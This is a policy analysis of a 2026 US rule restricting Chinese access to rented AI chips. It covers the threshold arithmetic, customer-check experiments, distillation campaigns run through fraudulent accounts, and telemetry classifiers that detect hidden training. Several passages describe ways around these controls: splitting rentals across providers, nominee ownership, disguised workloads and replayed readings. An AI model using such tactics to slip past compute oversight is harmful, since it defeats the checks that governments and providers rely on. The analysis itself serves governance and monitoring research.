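The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to AI technology without waiting for Congress. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence, under a recent executive order.

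The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are destined for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power (more than 12,000,000 TPP in total) to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

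A data centre that supplies enough computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it is located, including in Tokyo or Frankfurt. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

Suppose a US server maker sells 2,000 H200 chips to a provider in Japan in March. The provider has only Japanese customers, and the server maker knows of no plan to serve anyone else, so the sale needs no licence. In June a company from Shanghai asks to rent 800 of the chips. The server maker did nothing wrong in March, but the Japanese provider now needs a licence before it can accept the order. If the server maker had known in March that the Shanghai company would ask to rent the chips, it would have needed a licence to sell them.

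This part of the rule addresses an old weakness of end-use controls, which is that a buyer can change its plans after the seller has checked it. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. A foreign manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger machine, because the rule removes the EAR's usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a little controlled US content.

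A provider also can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's chips across "linked data centres", because the rule counts them together. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Shanghai company rents 400 chips in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka from a provider that runs the two sites as one system, the total is 800.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The stated penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that needs a new generation of chips every year or two. The deadline also limits BIS's May 2026 assurance that "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had.

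### Controlling the chip instead of the rental

The rule controls remote access without treating it as an export. Shipping chips has always counted as an export, and BIS makes the licence requirement for those shipments depend on whom the chips will serve. This gives the rule a stronger legal basis than the June order against Anthropic, which relied on the disputed claim that using a model amounts to exporting it. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it.

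The same approach seems to leave a gap within the United States. In export law, a transfer means a change of use or user within a foreign country. Chips that have never left the United States have not been exported or transferred, so the rule doesn't appear to stop a data centre in Virginia from renting thousands of them to a Chinese laboratory. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department cover that case, because the Act defines remote access by the distance between the user and the machine.

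The November rule also treats renting more leniently than buying. Under the January rule, BIS still presumed it would refuse a licence when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wanted to buy advanced chips. An application to rent the same chips to that subsidiary gets case-by-case review. This fits Egan and Heim's argument that rentals are easier to control than sales.

Besides its end-use control, the rule requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion more likely. Chips for companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter export rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

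### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip can work at several precisions, its TPP is the highest result. The calculation must use the chip's speed for ordinary calculations. For the H200, that is half the headline figure Nvidia advertises, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the numbers.

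At 8 bits, the H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a provider can supply at most 757 of these chips without a licence.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 574 |
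| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so the limit is about 95 servers of H200s or 42 of the newer B200s, a small part of a modern AI data centre. The Biden administration's 2023 order had provisionally set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, roughly 70 to 130 times higher than this limit, depending on the numerical precision.

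A developer could still train a capable model below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same TPP as the H200. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months. With 757 chips, it could have finished in about five months. Today's largest models need far more computation, so the limit would hold back a frontier laboratory much more than one repeating two-year-old work.

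TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A company that rents 757 of them for two years gets more than three times as much computation as one that rents 5,000 for a month, but only the second company's provider needs a licence. An annual limit on chip-hours would track the size of a training run better. It would require providers to add up each customer's use over time, which their billing records already let them do.

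### An end-use control that rarely asks about use

BIS calls the new requirement an end-use control. The "use" is installing chips in a data centre that serves certain customers, and a provider can usually apply the rule without knowing what those customers compute. The table shows how the rule applies to five hypothetical customers. All the data centres are in Japan, where the separate requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries does not apply.

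| Customer | Chips rented | Purpose | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory | 700 H200s from each of four unconnected providers | Frontier model | Apparently not |
| Singapore company with a hidden Chinese parent | 2,000 H200s | Frontier model | Yes, if the supplier has reason to know |
| Chinese hospital group | 800 H200s | Analysing medical scans | Yes |
| Chinese online retailer | 5,000 H200s | Recommending products | No |
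| Canadian laboratory | 50,000 H200s | Frontier model | No |

The Chinese laboratory has 2,800 chips, or about 44 million TPP, which is 3.7 times the threshold. No provider exceeds the threshold, and none has to tell the others or the government about its share. If the laboratory joined the four sites into one system, they might count as linked data centres, but a provider that sees only its own 700 chips might never learn that the sites were joined.

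Splitting an order across clusters in different cities to stay under the threshold slows a large training run, because the chips exchange data constantly and connections between cities are much slower than connections inside a building. Separate clusters would still work well for many smaller experiments, for producing training data and for answering users' questions. The threshold therefore makes the largest training runs harder but leaves much of a laboratory's other work unaffected.

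Egan and Heim's scheme would have the same gap if providers reported only customers above the threshold. A government could close it by collecting reports on smaller rentals and adding them up, but it would then have to monitor many more customers who have done nothing suspicious.

It is also unclear whether a provider should count each customer's rentals separately or add them together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to supplying "an entity". If a provider has to add up the rentals of all its Chinese customers, a hundred small firms with eight H200s each would put it over the limit, even though none of them could train a large model.

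The Singapore company is the hardest case to detect. The usual knowledge standard applies, and BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership or control. A supplier that ignored a Shanghai billing address would risk penalties. But if the parent company hid behind a nominee shareholder and paid a lawyer to produce clean documents, a careful supplier might find nothing and probably would not have broken the rule.

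The company may not need to hide its ownership if it is only an intermediary. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Malaysia for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The rule would cover such an arrangement above the threshold, because it applies to computing power that a data centre supplies "to or for" a Chinese company. But the data centre has to know who its tenant is working for.

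The hospital group has to apply for a licence because of where it is headquartered and how many chips it wants, even though medical scans are unrelated to the weapons and cyber-espionage that BIS gives as its reasons. BIS can consider the purpose only when it reviews the application, much as it does under the deemed-export rule once nationality has triggered the requirement. It may well grant the licence, but until then the hospitals have to wait or limit themselves to 757 chips.

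The retailer benefits from the only part of the rule that depends on use. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption spares some large businesses but brings back the problem the threshold was meant to avoid. Alibaba, for example, sells goods online and also trains advanced language models. If it rents 5,000 chips for recommendations and uses half of them to train a model at night, the provider's invoice looks the same. To rely on the exemption, a provider has to trust the customer's description or find some way to check the computation.

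The Canadian laboratory needs no licence, no matter how many chips it rents or how careless it is about safety. That makes sense if the aim is to slow China, but it does nothing to restrain reckless developers elsewhere, and concern about such developers was part of Anthropic's reason for limiting Fable 5.

### What the industry objects to

BIS issued the rule without first seeking public comments and is accepting them until 19 January 2027, so most formal objections have yet to appear. Morrison Foerster singles out two legal issues for comment, the level of the threshold and the way the rule combines linked data centres. It advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest. This would make that power easier to count but lose some of the efficiency that makes cloud computing cheap.

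The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about existing data centres are open to dispute. Companies had signed leases and bought chips in reliance on BIS's earlier opinions, and some now have 90 days to get a licence for a service that didn't need one when they began. BIS can reply that it has long warned about Chinese access to advanced chips. Even so, case-by-case review leaves providers unsure which customers they will be able to keep.

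Data centres in Asia bear part of the cost. According to reports in The Business Times, some have begun sounding out US clients to replace demand from China, and Malaysia plans to warn its data centres about companies on US blacklists. The exemption for chips going to US-headquartered companies also makes American tenants more attractive. A rule about Chinese customers may therefore strengthen American cloud companies in South-East Asia, which would make it harder to persuade foreign governments that the rule is purely about security.

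According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits. Tracking can show that a chip is still in the right building, but, like the supercomputer inspections of the 1990s, it doesn't reveal who is using the chip remotely unless the software also records the customer.

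### The first signs of an effect

The best-known evidence comes from unnamed people familiar with two Chinese laboratories, whom The Business Times cited a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

This is a forecast about a complete cut-off, which the rule doesn't impose. Moonshot could rent below the threshold, its providers could apply for licences, and existing services can continue until February. The sources may also have had reasons to exaggerate, such as winning sympathy for lighter rules or preparing investors for a delay. But the forecast fits what Moonshot was doing before the rule. In July it was seeking more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4, which it planned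 to make much larger than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

The other laboratory, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of a model called GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. The missed date is poor evidence about the rule, which had been in force for only a week, but it suggests that AI companies can slow a rival with limits that target a specific technique. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that the company says matches models three or four times its size.

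Rental prices provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Departing Chinese customers could explain the drop, but so could providers installing more chips or customers waiting for a newer model.

Moonshot launched K3 in July, so on its usual schedule K4 would appear in early 2027. If K4 has not been released by that summer, the rule will be one possible reason. Safeguards against distillation also tightened at about the same time, and K4 would take longer to train if it is much larger. Licence records could help separate these causes if BIS publishes how many rentals it refused and how many chips they involved.

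## Customer checks under test: field experiments and observed evasion

The November 2026 rule on rented chips relies on data centres to find out who really owns their customers. Banks and the firms that set up companies have had a similar duty for decades, and political scientists have posed as customers to test how well these businesses carry it out. AI companies have instead published counts of the forbidden customers they caught.

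### Posing as customers

A shell company does no real business. Most shell companies are legal, but one whose owner nobody can trace is useful for laundering money or evading sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says authorities must be able to find the real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification.

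To test this, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (*Global Shell Games*) posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries. The consultants said they wanted to set up a company confidentially, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would need. A firm met the standard if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, such as a notarised passport scan.

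Most firms never replied. In 22% of the replies, the firm asked for no identity documents, and in another 26% it asked for documents that fell short of the standard. In about a quarter, it asked for certified documents, and in the rest it refused the business. Outside the US sample, a customer who wanted an untraceable company would have had to email about 12 firms on average, including those that didn't answer.

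The researchers never bought a company, so some firms that offered one without requiring identification might have asked for it before completing the sale. Many countries, including the United States, did not regulate these firms at the time, so the experiment measured gaps in national law as well as firms breaking rules.

### Did signs of risk change anything?

The FATF expects firms to check riskier customers more closely. To test whether they do, Findley and colleagues randomly varied the emails. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The "corruption" customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, and the "terrorism" customer came from a country such as Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other emails kept the baseline customer but mentioned the FATF rule, mentioned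 penalties for breaking it, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The table gives the results outside the US sample.

| Email | No reply | Refused | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Corruption | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Terrorism | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| Mentions the rule | 49% | 9% | 17% | 16% | 9% |
| Mentions penalties | 50% | 8% | 16% | 19% | 8% |
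| Offers extra money | 50% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 6% |

The corruption customer was as likely as the baseline customer to get an offer that required no identification. Firms were more careful with the terrorism customer, but mostly by not replying. Among the firms that replied, 33% demanded certified documents from the corruption customer and 34% from the baseline customer. This difference hardly supports the researchers' claim that firms were less likely to demand them from the corruption customer, and suggests instead that firms treated the two almost identically once they had decided to answer.

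To test whether firms had stayed silent as a polite way of turning down a suspicious customer, the researchers sent those that hadn't replied a harmless follow-up asking only whether they were still in business. Over 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Still, the terrorism email cut the reply rate from 55% to 42%, so about a quarter of the firms that would have answered an ordinary customer seem to have avoided this one.

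Telling firms about the rule made no measurable difference, which suggests that ignorance wasn't the problem. But mentioning the US tax authority to American firms cut offers without identification from 11% to under 8%. Firms seem to pay more attention to an agency that can audit them than to an international standard.

The differences between countries support this. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample asked for notarised documents. A customer would have needed about 8 attempts to get a company without identification in rich countries but 25 in tax havens, and no firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records.

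### A second round, and the banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report that offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose. They call the comparison tentative because the two rounds used different lists of firms, but there is no sign of improvement.

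Public registers of company owners require owners to declare themselves but don't check what they declare. The British register has listed false entries such as a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. A supplier that asks AI customers to state their purpose but never checks their answers would have the same problem.

Banks have more staff and more to lose than firms that register companies, but Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude in *Banking bad?* that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. For this separate experiment, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies in places with different reputations. They then asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Signs of terrorist financing did lead to more refusals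 and more unanswered requests.

Greed doesn't explain this well, because banks were just as indifferent to whether the company claimed revenue of $500,000 or $30 million. The researchers think banks may follow routines, treating every customer the same regardless of risk or reward. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the real owner, so a hired representative's passport would have been enough.

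Senior FATF officials have made similar complaints. In 2019 David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and had too often become a tick-box exercise.

### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

Estimates of what share of criminal money authorities intercept are very low. The New Zealand financial news site interest.co.nz cites a 2011 United Nations figure of 0.2% worldwide and a 2016 Europol figure of 1.1% in Europe. *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect of all anti-money laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1%, and finds that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered.

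All these figures depend on an estimate of total criminal money, which nobody can observe. *Anti-money laundering* itself describes the data as poorly validated. But the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. For the true interception rate in Europe to be 10%, Europol would have had to overestimate criminal profits ninefold.

A more serious dispute is whether interception is the right measure. *Uncomfortable truths?* uses the share of criminal funds that authorities seize or confiscate as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness, and concludes that the present system is almost completely ineffective. That measure misses deterrence. If customer checks force a drug dealer to pay a launderer 20% instead of 10%, the dealer's extra loss does not appear in seizure statistics. The measure can also make the rules look more effective than they are, because police may seize money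 after a tip-off or a raid that had nothing to do with a bank's checks.

So the low figures are good evidence that the rules recover little money, but not that crime would be just as profitable without them.

### Has KYC succeeded in finance?

Banking proves that governments can impose customer checks almost everywhere. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared 61 countries and territories and found that even the worst had stricter rules on paper in 2015 than most of the best had in 1990. People who want such checks for computing power often go further and treat banking as proof that the checks work.

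The effect of KYC rules on behaviour is much less certain. Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant company-formation firms, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. In the experiments, firms and banks also barely responded to risk. So although KYC rules are well established in finance, it remains mostly unproven that they achieve their purpose.

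Far fewer firms can supply computing power at scale than can set up shell companies, which makes customer checks harder to evade. Suppose each supplier independently has an 8.4% chance of serving a forbidden customer without checking, the rate in the experiment outside the US sample. A customer would then have a 99% chance of finding at least one such supplier among 50, but only a 36% chance among five. Regulators can also audit five companies more easily than several thousand. Resellers weaken these advantages by giving customers more suppliers to try.

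### What AI companies have caught

Some AI companies exclude customers by location and ownership. For national security reasons, Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, whatever they intend to use it for. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The rule therefore forbids a lot of harmless work, and it failed to keep these users out.

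The largest known violations involve distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). That September, it reported campaigns by seven laboratories since the February report (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*). The table shows some of the counts.

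| Laboratory | Published | Period covered | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

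Much of this traffic came through resellers, which buy access under false identities and sell it on. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some resellers used credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and even a perfect check on whoever opened the account would not have stopped them.

Spreading requests over many accounts also makes it harder to judge each account by its record. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary business could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

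Anthropic also says Alibaba, which was excluded by both location and ownership, used Claude to build infrastructure for developing models and to research new model designs. The limit on Fable 5 was meant to hinder this type of frontier development, but Alibaba was using Anthropic's Opus models.

Only one of the misuse cases in the September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The safeguards on those models may have deterred laboratories. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers, which left less time for misuse. Anthropic may also have missed some cases.

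Other organisations have made similar accusations. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, notes that Google documented extraction attempts against its Gemini models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

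### What the accused say

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three laboratories accused in February had responded by publication. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is a common technique.

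After US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusation had no evidence or legal basis and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*). In September, the ministry again called the accusations baseless, according to Now財經台's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* (2026).

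Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique. It objects to laboratories using it on Claude without permission and through false accounts, so pointing out that distillation is common doesn't answer its complaint. The ministry's better argument is that Chinese models have sometimes appeared very soon after the American ones they supposedly copied, which seems to leave little time for copying. But Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, a short gap between releases doesn't rule out distillation.

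Independent researchers have also questioned the evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some pointed to a lack of proof and others to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report partly answers this criticism by attributing 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the months around K3's release, but it doesn't establish how much those exchanges contributed to K3. Outsiders can't check the attributions because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

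### What the counts leave out

A company can report only the violations it detects. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports Anthropic's June count for Alibaba, which was less than a fifth of the figure Anthropic published in September. Some of the increase must be traffic from July, but some may be earlier traffic that Anthropic had not yet recognised. DeepSeek's count also grew enormously after February, and the published figures don't separate growth in activity from improvements in detection.

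The counts also don't measure harm. A thousand exchanges about a hard programming problem may improve a rival model more than a million routine ones. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it hasn't said how much any particular Chinese model improved.

AI suppliers could copy the method of Findley and colleagues to estimate how often their checks miss forbidden customers. Testers would pose as such customers, some with obvious warning signs and some without, and the supplier would count how many got an account and how long each account lasted. Knowing the total number of attempts would let the supplier calculate a failure rate, which it can't do from a list of caught offenders alone.

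### When refused users turn to open-weight models

A customer who fails a check can use an open-weight model instead of a false identity if the model is good enough, and for much commercial work these models already are. China's Ministry of Commerce, which has an interest in making this point, cites nearly 200 US startups that asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

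The gap matters more for frontier research. In autumn 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a few months, which is a long time at the current pace. Fable 5.1, for example, was already well behind GPT-6 Astra on long engineering tasks about two months after its release. A laboratory limited to open-weight models could therefore be using research tools that are a generation or more behind.

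Suppose a laboratory is barred from using the best closed model, which would double the pace of its research, and the best open-weight model raises the pace by 60%. A project that would take 12 months with the closed model takes 15 months with the open one. If the laboratory manages to use the closed model half the time anyway, the project takes a little over 13 months, so the restriction still delays it by more than a month. But if open-weight models improve until they raise the pace by 90%, even a restriction that the laboratory never evades delays the project by less than three weeks.

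Distillation affects how long this gap lasts. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train several versions of its Qwen models. If open-weight models owe much of their progress to closed ones, better protection against distillation would make them worse substitutes and make every other restriction more effective. If Chinese laboratories would have made most of that progress anyway, as their government maintains, the gap will probably keep closing whatever American companies do.

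Tests of the substitutes' quality can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Someone who evaluated Kimi through Moonshot's service might have been testing Claude. Evaluators can avoid this by running Kimi's published weights on their own machines.

Another drawback of refusing a suspicious customer is that they may switch from Claude to an open-weight model, and Anthropic can then no longer read their requests, connect those requests to other accounts or warn the authorities.

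## Technical tests of what a computation is for

A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on rented chips sends no requests to the model's developer, but the company that owns the chips can still measure their activity. In experiments, researchers can usually tell from such measurements whether a chip is training an AI model. They can tell much less about the size of the whole project, and they have not yet run an experiment that uses the measurements to find out what a model is for.

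### What a provider can measure

A cloud provider collects a lot of data about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with their staff, sorts this data by how close it is to the work.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computation a customer could have done |
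| Cluster readings | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Whether many machines are working on one job |
| Machine readings | How busy the processors and memory are | Some do | What type of work the chips are doing |
| Code and data | Training program, training text | No | What model the customer is building |

Customers can hardly falsify the billing records. They can change their patterns of power and network use, but probably at a cost in speed.

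Code could reveal a model's design, and training data could reveal its subject, such as medical scans. Requests and answers can reveal even more, because people describe their work in them, but only the model's operator receives them.

### The 95% figure

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. Every job in the experiment behind this figure was AI training, so it could not have tested whether the classifiers can distinguish AI training from other computing jobs.

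*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published data from 3,430 jobs that the researchers ran on Nvidia V100 chips, training 26 variants of neural network from ten families. They labelled each job with the network it trained. Seven sensors per chip recorded readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Their best classifier correctly identified the network from about a minute of readings 93% of the time. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracy above 95% using summaries of each job's readings from start to finish.

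The classifiers could tell one network from another, but they were tested only on networks, so the results don't show whether they could tell a network from other kinds of computation.

The conditions were also easy, because the researchers ran the jobs themselves and nobody tried to disguise them. Many jobs used several chips, which produced 19,481 sets of readings. Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided these at random between training and testing, so the classifier may have been tested on jobs it was also trained on, using readings from different chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

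Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Three experiments have since done so.

### Telling training from other work

Training uses chips differently from inference, which means running a finished model. In inference, the chips pass text through the model in one direction. In training, they also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then they update the weights. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

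In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a chip's built-in readings can distinguish AI training from other work. They recorded nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included AI training, inference, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. It did almost as well on chip models excluded from its training data.

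The classifier also caught most disguised training, including nearly all disguised training that ran on several chips at once. But it sometimes missed more than half of the runs that used the hardest disguises it had not seen before.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% could still be a problem where training is rare. Suppose a data centre is allowed to run only inference, and 100 of its 10,000 jobs are hidden training. If the reported error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would catch 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 300 others, so about a quarter of its flags would be right. Waiting for repeated flags before acting would help, as it does with requests to a model.

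An inspector also has to trust the readings. A customer who rents chips can't normally alter them, because the provider controls the machine. But a company that owns its data centre could send false readings, or replay old ones while it trains a model in secret.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They then tested four ways to disguise a workload, each against a classifier whose training data included only the other three disguises. Three were detected at least 99% of the time. The remaining one was detected between 48% and 88% of the time, until an extra rule raised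 this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The drawback is that someone has to install the sensor and probably guard it. An inspector abroad would need the host country's consent, as with physical end-use checks.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar sensor. The operator declares its permitted work, the inspector records the current during that work, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current differs from the recorded pattern, so it needs no prior information about what training looks like. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

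If each of 10,000 chips in a large data centre raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate is uncertain, since the tested chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour.

An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, so a hospital that starts using a new program to read scans could trigger one just as a secret training run would. The inspector must also record every permitted type of work beforehand. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm was on almost continuously while the chip was idle. A worse failure occurs if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, because the monitor may then treat later training as normal and raise no alarm. This method could suit a data centre with a short, fixed list of permitted work, but it would be much harder to use in a public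 cloud where thousands of customers change their programs every day.

### Telling frontier training from small training

A classifier that recognises training on one chip can't tell whether 10,000 others are working on the same model. Providers can estimate the scale with simple arithmetic instead:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed used × seconds

For example, a provider can rent 757 H200s to a Chinese company without a licence under the November 2026 rule. If the chips average 40% of their peak 8-bit speed for 30 days, they perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. At that pace, the customer would take more than six months to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

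The estimate depends on the share of the chips' capacity in use. A provider that knew only that this share was between 20% and 60% would get an estimate between about 0.8 × 10^24 and 2.3 × 10^24. Power readings could narrow this range. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation is compatible with a given power reading. Kimpson reports that the limit is much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

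The total amount of computation only sets an upper limit on the size of any one training run. A customer could have used it to train a single large model or a hundred small ones, or to answer users' questions. Network traffic should help to distinguish these uses, but Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips together, and the current sensors measured only one. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that frontier training in 2024 would involve tens of thousands of chips, running at a fairly constant rate with little outside traffic. This is a plausible forecast of what a classifier would find, but it is not evidence from testing one.

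### Telling a permitted purpose from a forbidden one

Suppose a hospital and a frontier laboratory each train a model of the same design and size on the same number of chips. The hospital uses medical records and the laboratory uses text from the web. The chips would perform the same operations on different numbers, so their power use, memory use and network traffic would look nearly identical.

None of these experiments tried to separate such cases. Rahman and Tajdari wanted to detect training of any sort, so they even put small image-recognition exercises in the same category as training a 70-billion-parameter language model. They consider it an advantage that their readings reveal nothing about a customer's data. This protects the hospital's patients, but the two projects differ only in their data, so the readings can't be used to tell them apart.

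An inspector with access to the training data could tell these two apart. But the inspector might still be unable to distinguish the university safety group from a company building a product, because both could use the same text and almost the same code.

### Checks before the sale and afterwards

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to check whether buyers comply with export rules. Avellar and Grunewald think the US government could introduce all ten within about a year. Only two concern how the chips are used, and neither examines the computation itself.

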